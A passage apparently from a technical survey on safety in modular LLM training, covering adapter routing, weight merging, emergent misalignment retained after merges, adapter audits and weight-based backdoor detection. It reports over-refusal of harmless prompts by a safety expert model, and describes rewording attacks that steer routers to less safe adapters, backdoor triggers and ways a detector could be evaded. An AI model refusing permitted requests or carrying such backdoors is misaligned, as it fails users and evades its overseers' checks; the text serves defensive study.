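BAR resisted harmful requests better than the retrained model, but it failed to answer 12.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the retrained model. The safety expert alone failed on 11.6%, so BAR inherited the expert's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The retrained model might well be the better choice for a public chatbot, despite its lower safety score.

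### Whether late reinforcement learning erodes safety

Morrison and colleagues attribute BAR's safety score to the order of training stages. In an ordinary pipeline, reinforcement learning on maths and code comes after safety training and can erode its effects. In BAR, the safety expert never goes through those stages. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it directly. The closest evidence is that the maths expert's safety score rose by 2.7 points after reinforcement learning, while the code expert's fell by 2.0. Neither expert had trained on the new safety data, so these small changes are weak evidence of what would happen to a strongly aligned model.

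In a side experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the maths expert on maths data alone. It scored 32.2 on HarmBench, well below the starting model's 52.8, even though the network still included the frozen anchor. Mixing in the general instruction data used to train the starting model raised the score to 66.6. A frozen copy of the original weights does not preserve the original behaviour if other weights can override it. The complete BAR model also lost some conversational ability, scoring 38.7 on chat compared with the starting model's 48.9.

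The paper does not report where the router sends harmful prompts, but the best clue comes from tests with fewer active experts. With only one expert active per token, the maths score fell to 12.2, below that of the starting model, while safety stayed at 86.5. The HarmBench score was 80.6, far above the 62.8 of BAR without its safety expert, so the router must have sent many harmful prompts at least partly through the safety expert. This router was trained on safety examples, which a router for medicine, law and code normally would not be.

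### Routing between adapters

With isolated adapters, the same idea needs much less memory. If the router picks one option per prompt, the safety of the whole system is

ASR(system) = Σ qᵢ · ASRᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of harmful requests that go to adapter i, and ASRᵢ is the attack success rate on those requests. The unmodified model counts as one of the options.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model complied with 5.8% of harmful requests unmodified and 30.4% with the code adapter on. If a router sent one harmful request in five to the code adapter and the rest to the unmodified model, the system would comply with about 10.7% of them. An attacker who worded every request as a programming problem could push that rate towards 30.4%, so against a deliberate attacker the system is only about as safe as the least safe adapter they can reach by rewording requests.

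A router can send a harmful request in medical language to a less cautious medical adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) points out that the adapter's expertise can also make a harmful answer more harmful.

*RASET* (2026) found that routing depends more on a prompt's subject than on its intent. It examined mixture-of-experts models, which are large models with routing between feed-forward networks built into every layer. Changing a prompt from harmless to harmful while keeping its topic altered the routing much less than changing the topic did. Even refusals and compliant answers used nearly the same main experts. A developer therefore can't assume that a router will separate harmful requests from harmless ones unless someone has trained it to. The alternative is to make every adapter refuse reliably by itself, for instance with replay.

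### One choice per prompt or one per token

A prompt-level router reads the request and makes a single decision before the answer begins. A token-level router decides again for every token, often separately in each layer, so it can change experts when an answer moves from medicine to law. Both kinds can either select one adapter or blend several. A blend has the form

W + Σ ωᵢ BᵢAᵢ

which is a merge with new proportions for each prompt or token. Each adapter in it acts at reduced strength, so a blend can dilute a safety adapter just as a fixed merge can.

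In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) avoid the rescaling by choosing one adapter per token and applying it at full strength. This hard choice gives the router no gradient, because slightly raising a losing adapter's score doesn't change which adapter is chosen. They therefore use the hard choice to compute the output and the router's probabilities to compute the gradient. In tests on mathematics, common sense, medicine, reading and grammar, the method did about as well as blending or better, with far fewer weights to train.

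The skill adapters are only partly isolated here too. Molavi and colleagues freeze them but train one small additional adapter on the attention layers, using up to 1,000 examples from each subject. Every skill adapter then works with attention layers it was not trained with. A safety test run on the skill adapters before this step would not cover the finished system.

### Routers that drift during fine-tuning

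A router with trained weights can itself forget. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three mixture-of-experts models. Earlier work had shown that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts, and that disabling those experts makes the models much less safe. That finding is compatible with routing by topic, since refusal can depend on the experts that the router chooses for a topic.

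The researchers compared each model's routing of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning:

drift = KL(routing in the aligned model ‖ routing in the fine-tuned model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of routing probabilities are identical. Drift and harmfulness rose together during training, even on 5,500 harmless Alpaca examples. Adding harmful examples made both much larger.

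Their remedy measures this drift on 100 harmful instructions and adds it to the training loss. It resembles DER, but compares routing probabilities instead of next-token scores. After fine-tuning on 5,000 conversation summaries and 500 harmful examples, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful requests. The penalty reduced this to 5% and barely changed the model's summarisation score. Adding safe examples to the data instead reduced it to 46%.

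The method also worked on much larger models than most research on this subject uses. In models trained on 500 purely harmful examples, it reduced unsafe answers from 79% to 3% for Llama 4 Scout and from 78% to 8% for the 141-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x22B.

These results do not prove that changed routing causes the loss of safety. The penalty also acts on the weights that produce the router's input, so it may work partly by keeping the model's representation of harmful requests stable. *RASET* found that safety behaviour can change with little change in the main experts, which is consistent with this explanation. In their main comparisons, Kim and colleagues measured harmfulness, task performance and general knowledge, but not over-refusal.

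### A router with nothing to train

Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, remove the problem of drift by using a router that training never touches. Before a language model processes a prompt, it looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Latent-LoRA averages these embeddings over the prompt. After each task, it describes where that task's training prompts lie with a few bell-shaped distributions, known as a Gaussian mixture. For a new prompt x, the router then computes

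p(t | x) = likelihood of x under task t / sum of its likelihoods under all tasks

and blends the tasks' adapters in these proportions. The embeddings stay frozen, so fine-tuning cannot shift the router's input. Adding a task requires no old training data, only a new mixture and an update to a statistic that all tasks share.

The table compares it with O-LoRA, which adds up all its adapters for every prompt, and GainLoRA, which trains a gate for each adapter and needs a second mechanism to stop the gates from forgetting. The model is T5-Large, and the benchmark has 15 language tasks. Forgetting is the average drop from each task's best score to its final score. Each entry gives the results for two task orders.

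| Method | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 27.91 / 33.35 | 17.23 / 11.11 |
| GainLoRA | 46.77 / 47.25 | 2.14 / 2.12 |
| Latent-LoRA, no router | 33.30 / 35.90 | 12.94 / 8.83 |
| Latent-LoRA | 48.60 / 49.75 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

The third row shows that the router accounts for most of the reduction in forgetting. Latent-LoRA already trains its adapters to interfere little with each other, but adding them all together still caused substantial forgetting. On Llama-2-13B, the largest model in the study, forgetting with the router was again 0.01.

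None of these benchmarks measures refusal, and the router could cause problems with it. Averaging the embeddings discards word order, so the router responds almost entirely to vocabulary. A question about avoiding an overdose and one about causing it share most of their words, so both would probably go to a medical adapter. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues acknowledge that the router may not reliably distinguish tasks with very similar text. A later task with similar vocabulary could also receive prompts that used to go elsewhere, even though no part of the router was retrained.

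### Falling back to the unmodified model

The probabilities in Latent-LoRA always add up to one over the known tasks, so a prompt that resembles none of them still gets an adapter. If the prompt's likelihood is 10⁻⁴⁰ under medicine and 10⁻⁴² under law, the router gives medicine a weight of 99%, because it compares the tasks only with each other and doesn't check whether any of them fits the prompt.

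A developer could correct this by setting a minimum likelihood below which every adapter stays off. Alternatively, they could add a "general" task whose adapter is all zeros, so that the router could assign ordinary conversation and a sample of harmful requests to the unmodified model. Latent-LoRA includes neither change, and both would need testing on harmful requests that use specialist vocabulary, because those are the most likely to activate an adapter anyway.

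Falling back to the unmodified model helps only if that model is the safest option, which it usually is when skill adapters are added to a well-aligned model. In *CLEAR*, the adapter supplies the safety training, so a harmful prompt that the gate misses goes to the less safe model. Whether a router should use the adapter when it is unsure therefore depends on where the developer has put the safety training.

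BAR's anchor contains the original feed-forward networks, but it works alongside averaged attention layers and four other active experts. Even giving the anchor all the weight would not restore the starting model exactly, because the attention layers would still be averaged.

### Training a router for safe answers

A router can also learn directly from safety examples. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes a router trained this way to identify the type of harm in a response the model has already written, so that a matching adapter can correct it. The router matched or beat every model that the researchers had only prompted to do the same job, including one with six times as many parameters. Rewording the request should be less likely to mislead a router that reads the response, but any harm the router misses still goes uncorrected.

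Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, built a safe system from unsafe adapters. Their method, SafeMoE, is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' routing penalty of the same name. They trained up to 18 LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, each only on harmful answers from one category, such as cybercrime or economic crime. They then froze the adapters and trained a router on 800 safe, informative answers from GPT-4. The router chooses two adapters for each token in each layer and sets how much each contributes.

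With all 18 adapters, the share of safe answers rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, averaged over the harm categories. The answers' informativeness score rose from 5.6 to 8.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. The router had seen safe examples from only four categories, but safety improved in all the others. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the over-refusal rate was only 1.9%.

The researchers varied the adapters while keeping the 800 router examples the same. The figures are ranges over four harm categories.

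| Adapters | Safe answers (%) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on harmful answers | 73.5–93.7 | 7.2–7.8 |
| Trained on refusals only | 98.1–100 | 5.0–5.4 |
| Trained on 8,000 safe answers | 84–93.9 | 7.8–8.6 |
| Trained on specialist knowledge | 9.2–23.7 | 1.8–2.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to a developer who wants to add skills. Those adapters had learned medicine, cybersecurity, finance and mental health, and a router trained on safe answers could not make them safe. A router can only choose among the changes that the adapters make, and these adapters had not learned to refuse harmful requests or answer them suitably. Mistral-7B also had little safety behaviour of its own. The experiment did not test an aligned model with a proper fallback, where the result might differ.

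It is less clear why combining harmful adapters can produce safe answers, but part of the explanation seems to be that the router can choose again as the answer develops. In a simpler version with one adapter per token, 84% of answers were safe. When the router chose one adapter based on the end of the prompt and kept it for the whole answer, the model became unsafe again, even with the same adapters and safety examples.

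The model is also safe only while the router is working. Hashemzadeh and colleagues warn that the harmful knowledge remains intact in the adapters, so anyone with access to the weights could bypass the router or merge an adapter into the base model. They also report lower scores on MMLU and school mathematics. In an automated jailbreak test based on HarmBench, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time, but the same model gave safe answers to only 82.5% of plain HarmBench requests. An attack should succeed at least as often as a plain request, so the two tests must have used different prompts or standards. The 1% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the system fails.

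## Merging when one component is misaligned

The unsafe specialists that Hammoud and colleagues merged refused too few harmful requests. An adapter can also carry emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) measures how much of this broad misbehaviour remains after a merge.

They used published LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. These adapters are "model organisms", to which researchers give a fault on purpose in order to study it. Zhou and Rodolà mixed each one with a second adapter:

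ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ) · ΔW(misaligned) + λ · ΔW(other)

The mixing weight λ is the second adapter's share of the merge. In the main experiments, they first rescaled that adapter so that both updates were the same size in every part of the model. Otherwise, the same λ could produce different amounts of dilution with different partners.

An AI judge scored the answers for alignment and coherence, much as in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. The main measure was

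retention = rate of misaligned answers after merging / rate before merging

Neither model gave any misaligned answers without an adapter, so a retention of zero means the misbehaviour is gone. When both adapters were misaligned, the rate "before merging" was the average of their rates, weighted by 1 − λ and λ.

### One misaligned adapter or two

The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment retained on eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly or what to do when bored. The misaligned partner was the adapter trained on the other subject.

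| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama, benign partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Merging the medical and financial adapters kept between 83% and 96% of the broad misalignment at every mixing weight, so flawed adapters from different subjects don't cancel out. An equal mix with a benign adapter left about 1%, although half of the harmful update was still in the weights. Merging can therefore dilute a harmful adapter, just as it diluted the safety adapter in Kozodoi and colleagues' five-way average.

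The two misaligned adapters probably reinforce each other because they change the model in a similar way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three published adapters trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, all for the same Qwen model. The adapters shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

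This may not hold for every kind of harmful data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. A merge of a medical adapter with an insecure-code adapter, which Zhou and Rodolà did not test, might therefore keep much less of the broad misalignment than a merge of medical and financial adapters.

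### Broad harm fades before narrow harm

Zhou and Rodolà also measured the behaviour that each adapter had been trained for. They used eight medical versions of the general questions for the medical adapters, such as how a doctor could make money quickly, and wrote a matching set themselves for the financial adapters.

Broad misalignment faded faster than narrow misalignment as more of a benign adapter was mixed in. With the medical adapter on Qwen, narrow retention was 8 percentage points higher than broad retention at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misbehaviour remained, compared with 37% of the narrow. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, narrow retention was significantly higher in 22 of the 28 comparisons and significantly lower in none. Most of the six inconclusive comparisons were at the ends of the range, where either little or almost all of the misbehaviour had faded.

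The choice of partner made little difference to this order. On Llama, a mathematics adapter, a retrieval adapter and random numbers of the same size all gave the same pattern, so the partner doesn't need to have learned anything good. In one test with random numbers on Qwen, 38% of the broad and 67% of the narrow medical misbehaviour remained. For the financial adapter, the two figures were nearly equal, at 87% and 88%.

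Zhou and Rodolà also merged without rescaling, as developers normally do, and the mathematics adapter still gave the same order. The retrieval adapter was so strong that a 10% share of it removed both kinds of misbehaviour at once. The mixing weight alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm a real merge will leave.

### Why averaging does not predict the difference

Linear averaging multiplies every number in the misaligned update by the same factor, 1 − λ. Broad and narrow harm can still shrink at different rates, because behaviour depends nonlinearly on the weights.

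Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever the update's push towards harm exceeds 1, and this push is 3 on medical questions and 1.5 on general ones. Multiplying the update by 0.6 reduces the push to 1.8 and 0.9, so the medical answers stay harmful while the general ones become safe.

This is only a sketch, but Li and colleagues' results fit it. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The further away a group of prompts was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. General questions would then start with a weaker push toward harmful answers than medical ones, and the model would stop answering them harmfully sooner.

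Zhou and Rodolà instead attribute the difference to redundancy. They argue that several parts of the update can produce the narrow behaviour, while the broad behaviour needs more of the update to be intact. To test this, they deleted random entries from each misaligned update without merging it. When they kept 60% of the entries, about 30% of the narrow misbehaviour remained on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad misbehaviour. Deleting random entries can also weaken the update as a whole, so this test doesn't cleanly separate the effect of redundancy from that of strength.

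The experiment rules out the explanation that broad misalignment depends on many small changes that merging loses. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of the broad and 86% of the narrow misbehaviour on Qwen. Keeping a random quarter preserved none of either.

### What a clean test can miss

Suppose an adapter gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. With the retention rates for Qwen at λ = 0.4, the merged model would give misaligned answers to 3% of the general questions and 22% of the medical ones. A tester who sampled 50 independent answers to general questions would have about a one in five chance of seeing no misaligned ones. Zhou and Rodolà warn that merging can remove the signal that would have led a developer to look for the narrow harm, which here is the bad medical advice.

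The merged model therefore needs tests in the subject of every component, even if it passes a general test. The type of task in those tests also matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment usually shows most strongly when the test uses the same task as the harmful training, such as giving advice, and that changing the task reduces it more than changing the topic. An adapter trained on harmful medical conversations could look safe in a multiple-choice medical exam and still give a patient dangerous advice.

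Training-time defences can produce the same misleading result. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested steering along persona directions while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. At the strongest setting, general misalignment fell from 4.01% to 0.08%, but misalignment on code stayed at about 51%. On legal data, the same setting reduced general misalignment from 25.3% to 1.0% and misalignment on legal topics from 22.7% to 3.9%.

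Broad misalignment can also remain in a model but appear only on certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual general questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3%. This experiment mixed data rather than weights, so a merged model may behave differently. But the general questions in Zhou and Rodolà's test contained no such cue, so the 1% that remained after an equal merge could underestimate the rate on prompts that contain one.

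The size of these effects in ordinary merges is uncertain. Zhou and Rodolà tested only LoRA adapters, on two model families, and all the misaligned adapters were model organisms. Merging complete models also changes parts that the adapters leave alone, such as the output layer. A second AI judge largely agreed with the first, as did a person who scored 62 answers and agreed on whether they were misaligned in 90% of cases. Each of the main comparisons uses about 1,400 coherent answers, but there were only eight questions of each kind. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers would.

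### TIES and DARE

Zhou and Rodolà repeated the merge with a benign partner using five merging rules. Each entry gives the remaining broad misbehaviour, then the narrow, in per cent. They used smaller samples than in the main experiment, so the figures for linear averaging differ slightly from those above. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest changes before averaging.

| Rule | Qwen, λ = 0.1 | Qwen, λ = 0.3 | Llama, λ = 0.1 | Llama, λ = 0.3 |
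|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | 85 / 85 | 34 / 50 | 63 / 82 | 16 / 46 |
| DARE | 86 / 85 | 30 / 55 | 71 / 87 | 17 / 36 |
| Magnitude pruning | 76 / 82 | 20 / 44 | 70 / 87 | 14 / 36 |
| TIES | 48 / 66 | 8 / 30 | 39 / 65 | 9 / 16 |
| DARE+TIES | 55 / 73 | 13 / 36 | 37 / 73 | 12 / 29 |

DARE preserved about as much of both behaviours as linear averaging did, as expected, since the two rules give the same weights on average. TIES and DARE+TIES removed much more of both. They also removed a somewhat larger share of the broad behaviour than of the narrow one, so the problem for testing remains. TIES on Qwen at λ = 0.3 left 8% of the broad misbehaviour and 30% of the narrow misbehaviour.

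This looks like the opposite of Kozodoi and colleagues' result, in which TIES preserved refusals far better than averaging did. The number of adapters may explain the difference. Averaging five adapters cuts each update to a fifth of its strength, which gives TIES a large advantage, while a two-way merge with λ = 0.1 leaves the first update at 90%. But the two experiments also measured different behaviours, and neither tested this explanation. For now, a developer can't rely on TIES either to preserve a safety adapter or to remove a harmful one.

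### Abilities that need joint training

Merging can also fail to produce an ability that neither component has. Zhou and Rodolà showed this with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about a model's internal activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). When asked to name a secret word that another model was hiding, an oracle trained on two tasks together was right 23.7% of the time. Oracles trained on either task alone were right at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of the two single-task oracles exceeded 12.6%. A weighted sum of the two separate updates could not produce most of the joint oracle's update.

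Merging might lose a safety behaviour in the same way, such as the ability to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that sounds similar. If one team trains an adapter only on refusals and another trains one only on helpful answers, neither training run requires the model to make that distinction. The merged model might refuse too much or too little, whatever the mixing weights. However, an aligned starting model can already make the distinction to some extent, whereas the oracles' starting model had no such ability with secret words.

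The closest evidence is the merge by Choudhary and colleagues that lost the ability to grade harmful prompts, but one of the two specialists had that ability before the merge. A proper test would compare a merge with joint training on the same refusals and the same harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and would measure both attack success rate and over-refusal.

Nadaf studied misalignment itself by comparing joint training with merging. For joint training, Nadaf trained one Qwen2.5-14B model on insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice together. For the merge, Nadaf trained a separate adapter on each subject's share of the data and added up the four updates at full strength. Nadaf also trained a control model on four harmless subjects together.

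The main measure was how much more likely each model had become to give prewritten misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. It is given in nats, and an increase of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely. The last column shows how often an AI judge found the model's own answers misaligned.

| Model | Misaligned answers (nats) | Aligned answers (nats) | Difference | Judged misaligned (%) |
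|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, harmful data | +128.2 | +83.9 | 44.4 | 26.9 |
| Merge of four harmful adapters | +115.6 | +62.1 | 53.5 | Not tested |
| Joint training, harmless data | +115.2 | +77.2 | 38.0 | 1.0 |

The merged model was less misaligned than the jointly trained model and no worse than the harmless control on the first measure, which Nadaf had chosen in advance. But it was the worst of the three when measured by the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. The first measure is also a poor guide to behaviour, because harmless training raised it almost as much as harmful training did, even though the two resulting models' own answers differed greatly.

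The four separate adapters had raised the first measure by 118.0 nats on average, and Nadaf's merge kept 98% of that increase. But harmless training reached nearly the same value, so only the merged model's answers could show whether the misbehaviour had survived too. The result is therefore compatible with Zhou and Rodolà's finding that shared misalignment survives, but doesn't confirm it.

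## What can be audited in each design

Zhou and Rodolà knew which of their adapters were misaligned, because other researchers had published them for that purpose. A developer who downloads adapters from a public site usually has only a name, a short description and the weights. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, propose two checks before merging any of them:

1. The adapter's configuration file must name exactly the base model that the developer plans to use.
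2. The adapter must change the model enough to matter. They measure its size as √(Σ ‖s · BA‖²), summed over all the matrices it changes, where s is the adapter's scaling factor. The result must exceed 1.0.

Both checks come from problems with existing adapters. One "code" adapter for Llama 3.1 had a size of 0.02 and did practically nothing. Another was listed on the site for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file specified Llama 3. The two models have the same dimensions, so the adapter loads without an error.

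To see how common such problems are, they sampled 80 adapters from search results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Half were for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and half for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six (7.5%) passed, all of them for Llama. For three other models, between 7.5% and 12.5% passed.

The failure rate of more than 90% shows how rarely a developer who picks adapters from search results would get one that fits, not how many public adapters are defective. Of the 80, 18 would not load, and 41 of the remaining 62 were listed for a different base model. Nearly all the Mistral adapters were for version 0.1 or 0.2, where they may work well. The 11 adapters whose updates were too small are a clearer sign of poor quality, though the size check is crude. A general-language adapter passed with a size of only 1.07, yet it lowered the model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test,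 by 5.3 points, while a maths adapter 15 times its size lowered it by 4.7. An adapter just below the threshold could therefore also have a real effect.

### What one bad adapter does to a merge

Aharon and colleagues added several sets of adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength and measured how far the GSM8K score fell from its original 70.7%.

| Adapters in the merge | Fall in GSM8K score (points) |
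|---|---|
| Four that passed both checks | 9.2 |
| The same four and the near-empty adapter | 9.6 |
| The same four and the wrong-base adapter | 32.7 |
| Two that passed, the near-empty one and the wrong-base one | 21.7 |

In the paper's main comparison, the measured damage roughly doubled, from 9.2 to 21.7 points, but that comparison also removes two good adapters. Adding the wrong-base adapter to an otherwise unchanged set is a cleaner test, and it more than tripled the damage.

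The wrong base may not be the only cause. This adapter's size is about 46, nearly three times that of the largest adapter that passed. Aharon and colleagues do not report how it performs on Llama 3, or on Llama 3.1 at reduced strength, so it might be too strong or badly trained.

A quick test of behaviour would have missed the wrong-base adapter, because on ten short prompts it changed the model's next-token predictions by an amount within the range of the four good adapters. The error was visible only in the configuration file, which anyone can edit. Aharon and colleagues also recommend recording a hash of the base model, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. An auditor can use it to check which base model they have, but not to prove which one the adapter's maker used.

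The choice of merging rule still mattered with the four good adapters. In the main experiment, adding them at full strength lowered the GSM8K score from 70.7% to 60.3% and the HumanEval code score from 62.8% to 44.5%. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 kept GSM8K at 70.5% and TIES at 71.2%, though both lost between six and nine points on code. No adapter had clearly improved GSM8K by itself, so a merge that barely changed the model would score well on it.

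None of these tests measured refusal. Both checks establish only that an adapter fits the model. Aharon and colleagues warn that an adapter can pass them and still contain a backdoor or make the model easier to jailbreak.

### Tracing and undoing a change

Knowing where each part came from helps only if the developer can still find that part in the finished system. The designs differ on whether this is possible, and on three related questions.

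| Design | Can one trace a change to its source? | Can one undo it? | Can one test it alone? | Does that test predict the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated adapters | Yes, to one file | Yes, by switching the adapter off | Yes | Yes, if only one is on at a time |
| Sequential fine-tuning | Only roughly, by testing after each round | Only by returning to a saved checkpoint | Only the first round | No |
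| Linear merge | Partly, by leaving out one update at a time | Yes, by subtracting a stored update | Yes, before merging | Not reliably |
| TIES merge | Partly, in the same way | Generally only by merging again | Yes, before merging | Not reliably |
| Routing | Yes, if the system records the router's choices | Partly, since the router must adjust | Yes | Only together with a test of the router |

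Sequential fine-tuning is the hardest to undo. Suppose a developer teaches a model medicine, then law, then code, and later finds that the medical data contained dangerous advice. Returning to the checkpoint from before medicine also removes law and code, so the developer must retrain both. Each checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, whereas the four adapters that passed the audit take between 13 and 105 megabytes each. If the developer used folded-in adapters, the stored adapter files can replace the checkpoints, but the developer can still cleanly undo the stages only in reverse order.

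Even with the saved checkpoints, it is also hard to trace harm to a single round of fine-tuning. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, training on science questions did little harm to Llama when it came first and much more when it came last. A rise in ASR after the third round is therefore partly due to the earlier rounds.

A linear merge is easier to undo because the merged weights are a plain sum:

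θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σ λᵢτᵢ

Subtracting λₖτₖ removes component k, apart from rounding errors. *Modular Delta Merging with Orthogonal Constraints* (2025) uses this property after making each new update perpendicular to the earlier ones. The developer must store the altered update, because subtracting the original one would remove the wrong amount. With simple averaging, after removing one of N models, the developer must also multiply the remaining update by N/(N − 1) to get the average of the others.

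Subtracting an update from a TIES merge generally doesn't remove its effect. In the three-weight example from the beginning, safety training changed the weights by (4, 0, −3), maths by (−1, 3, 2) and code by (−2, 1, 2), and TIES without trimming merged them into (4, 2, 2). Subtracting the code update gives (6, 1, 0), whereas merging only safety and maths would have given (4, 3, −3). TIES had discarded the safety value on the third weight, and subtraction can't restore it. A developer who kept all the updates can run TIES again without code. Rerunning the merge also works for MagMax, and for DARE if the developer also recorded which entries it dropped.

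*Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) avoids the problem by not producing a single merged model. It stores a small set of weight components, about as large as two or more models, and rebuilds each specialist as a weighted sum of them. If there are fewer components than independent specialists, some rebuilt models will only be approximations. The method also lacks part of merging's appeal, which was having one model that does everything.

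If a developer deletes an expert from a routed system, the router sends the requests it used to handle to other experts, which may refuse less readily. Removing an expert from BAR would also change the average of the shared attention layers, so the developer would have to test the remaining experts again.

### How many combinations need testing

Ten isolated adapters used one at a time need ten tests, plus one of the original model. If users can switch on any selection of them, the number of non-empty combinations is

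2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

To test all 1,023 combinations of ten adapters on 240 harmful requests each, the developer would have to collect and judge 245,520 answers. That is feasible for a small model, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each new adapter, reaching 1,048,575 with twenty. Ten adapters give the same number if each can be off or on at one of three strengths. A router that can blend adapters in any proportion has infinitely many possible settings, so the developer cannot test them all.

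Merged and sequentially trained models are easier to audit in one respect, because the developer releases one fixed set of weights and can concentrate all testing on it. But each update produces a new model and makes the old results out of date. A developer with isolated adapters can get much of the same benefit by allowing only a short list of tested combinations.

### Inspecting the weights alone

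Behavioural tests can miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as Qi and colleagues' three nonsense words. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tried to find backdoors without running the model.

Their detector looks at an adapter's updates to the four attention matrices in one layer. From each it computes five statistics, which makes 20 per adapter. Four of them depend on the update's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. They are the largest value, the overall size of the update, and

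concentration = σ₁ / Σσⱼ
entropy = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ

A rank-16 update that acts equally in 16 directions has a concentration of 1/16 and an entropy of log 16, while one that acts in a single direction has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, measures how much a few extreme entries dominate the matrix. The idea is that a simple rule, such as "answer HACKED when you see this word", should leave a concentrated update.

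For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean adapters and 100 with backdoors. Each classifier correctly labelled all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 of each kind.

The test was easier than screening a public site would be. It used only two kinds of trigger, the letters "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both also appeared in the data used to fit the classifier. The adapters in the main experiment changed a single late layer, the same one the detector examined. In a separate comparison, clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart when the change was in an early layer.

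An unfamiliar backdoor might spread its update over many directions, which would lower the concentration and raise the entropy towards ordinary values. The update might also be in the feed-forward layers, which this detector doesn't check. Or the backdoor might involve more complicated behaviour than a fixed reply, such as giving bad medical advice only to certain users, which could need an update much like the one for a genuine medical skill. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and note that one who did could try to spread the update out.

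The detector's perfect score on 100 adapters also doesn't rule out false alarms. Only 50 of those adapters were clean, so the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent. If it were 1%, and one in every thousand adapters on a site had a backdoor, the detector would flag about ten clean adapters for each backdoored one. It would still be useful for choosing which adapters to examine more closely.

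The method works better on designs that keep updates separate. Once a developer has merged ten adapters into one set of weights, subtracting the base model recovers only their combined update, in which a concentrated change may no longer stand out. Inspecting weights this way also does not measure how often a model refuses. Even the refusal direction, which is much more closely related to refusal, predicted refusal rates poorly.

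### When the parts pass and the whole fails

The figures from Aharon and colleagues allow a rough test of whether adding up the results for single adapters predicts the result of merging them. On Llama, the four good adapters used separately changed the GSM8K score by −4.7, −5.3, −2.2 and +1.6 points, a total loss of 10.6. The full-strength merge came close to that, losing 10.5 points in one run and 9.2 in another. On Mistral, two adapters changed the score by +2.9 and −13.3 points, a total loss of 10.4, but the merge lost only 5.1, about half the predicted amount.

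Even this requires testing every part on every task. Aharon and colleagues found that the code adapter alone lowered the HumanEval score by three points, while merging all four adapters lowered it by 18.3. The maths, medical and general adapters may have caused most of the larger drop, but nobody had tested them separately on HumanEval.

The safety of the parts is not a reliable guide to the safety of the merged model, since Hammoud and colleagues produced merged models that were less safe than any of their parts. Choudhary and colleagues' merged models would have done well on a refusal test, even though they had lost the grading specialist's ability to judge how harmful a prompt was.

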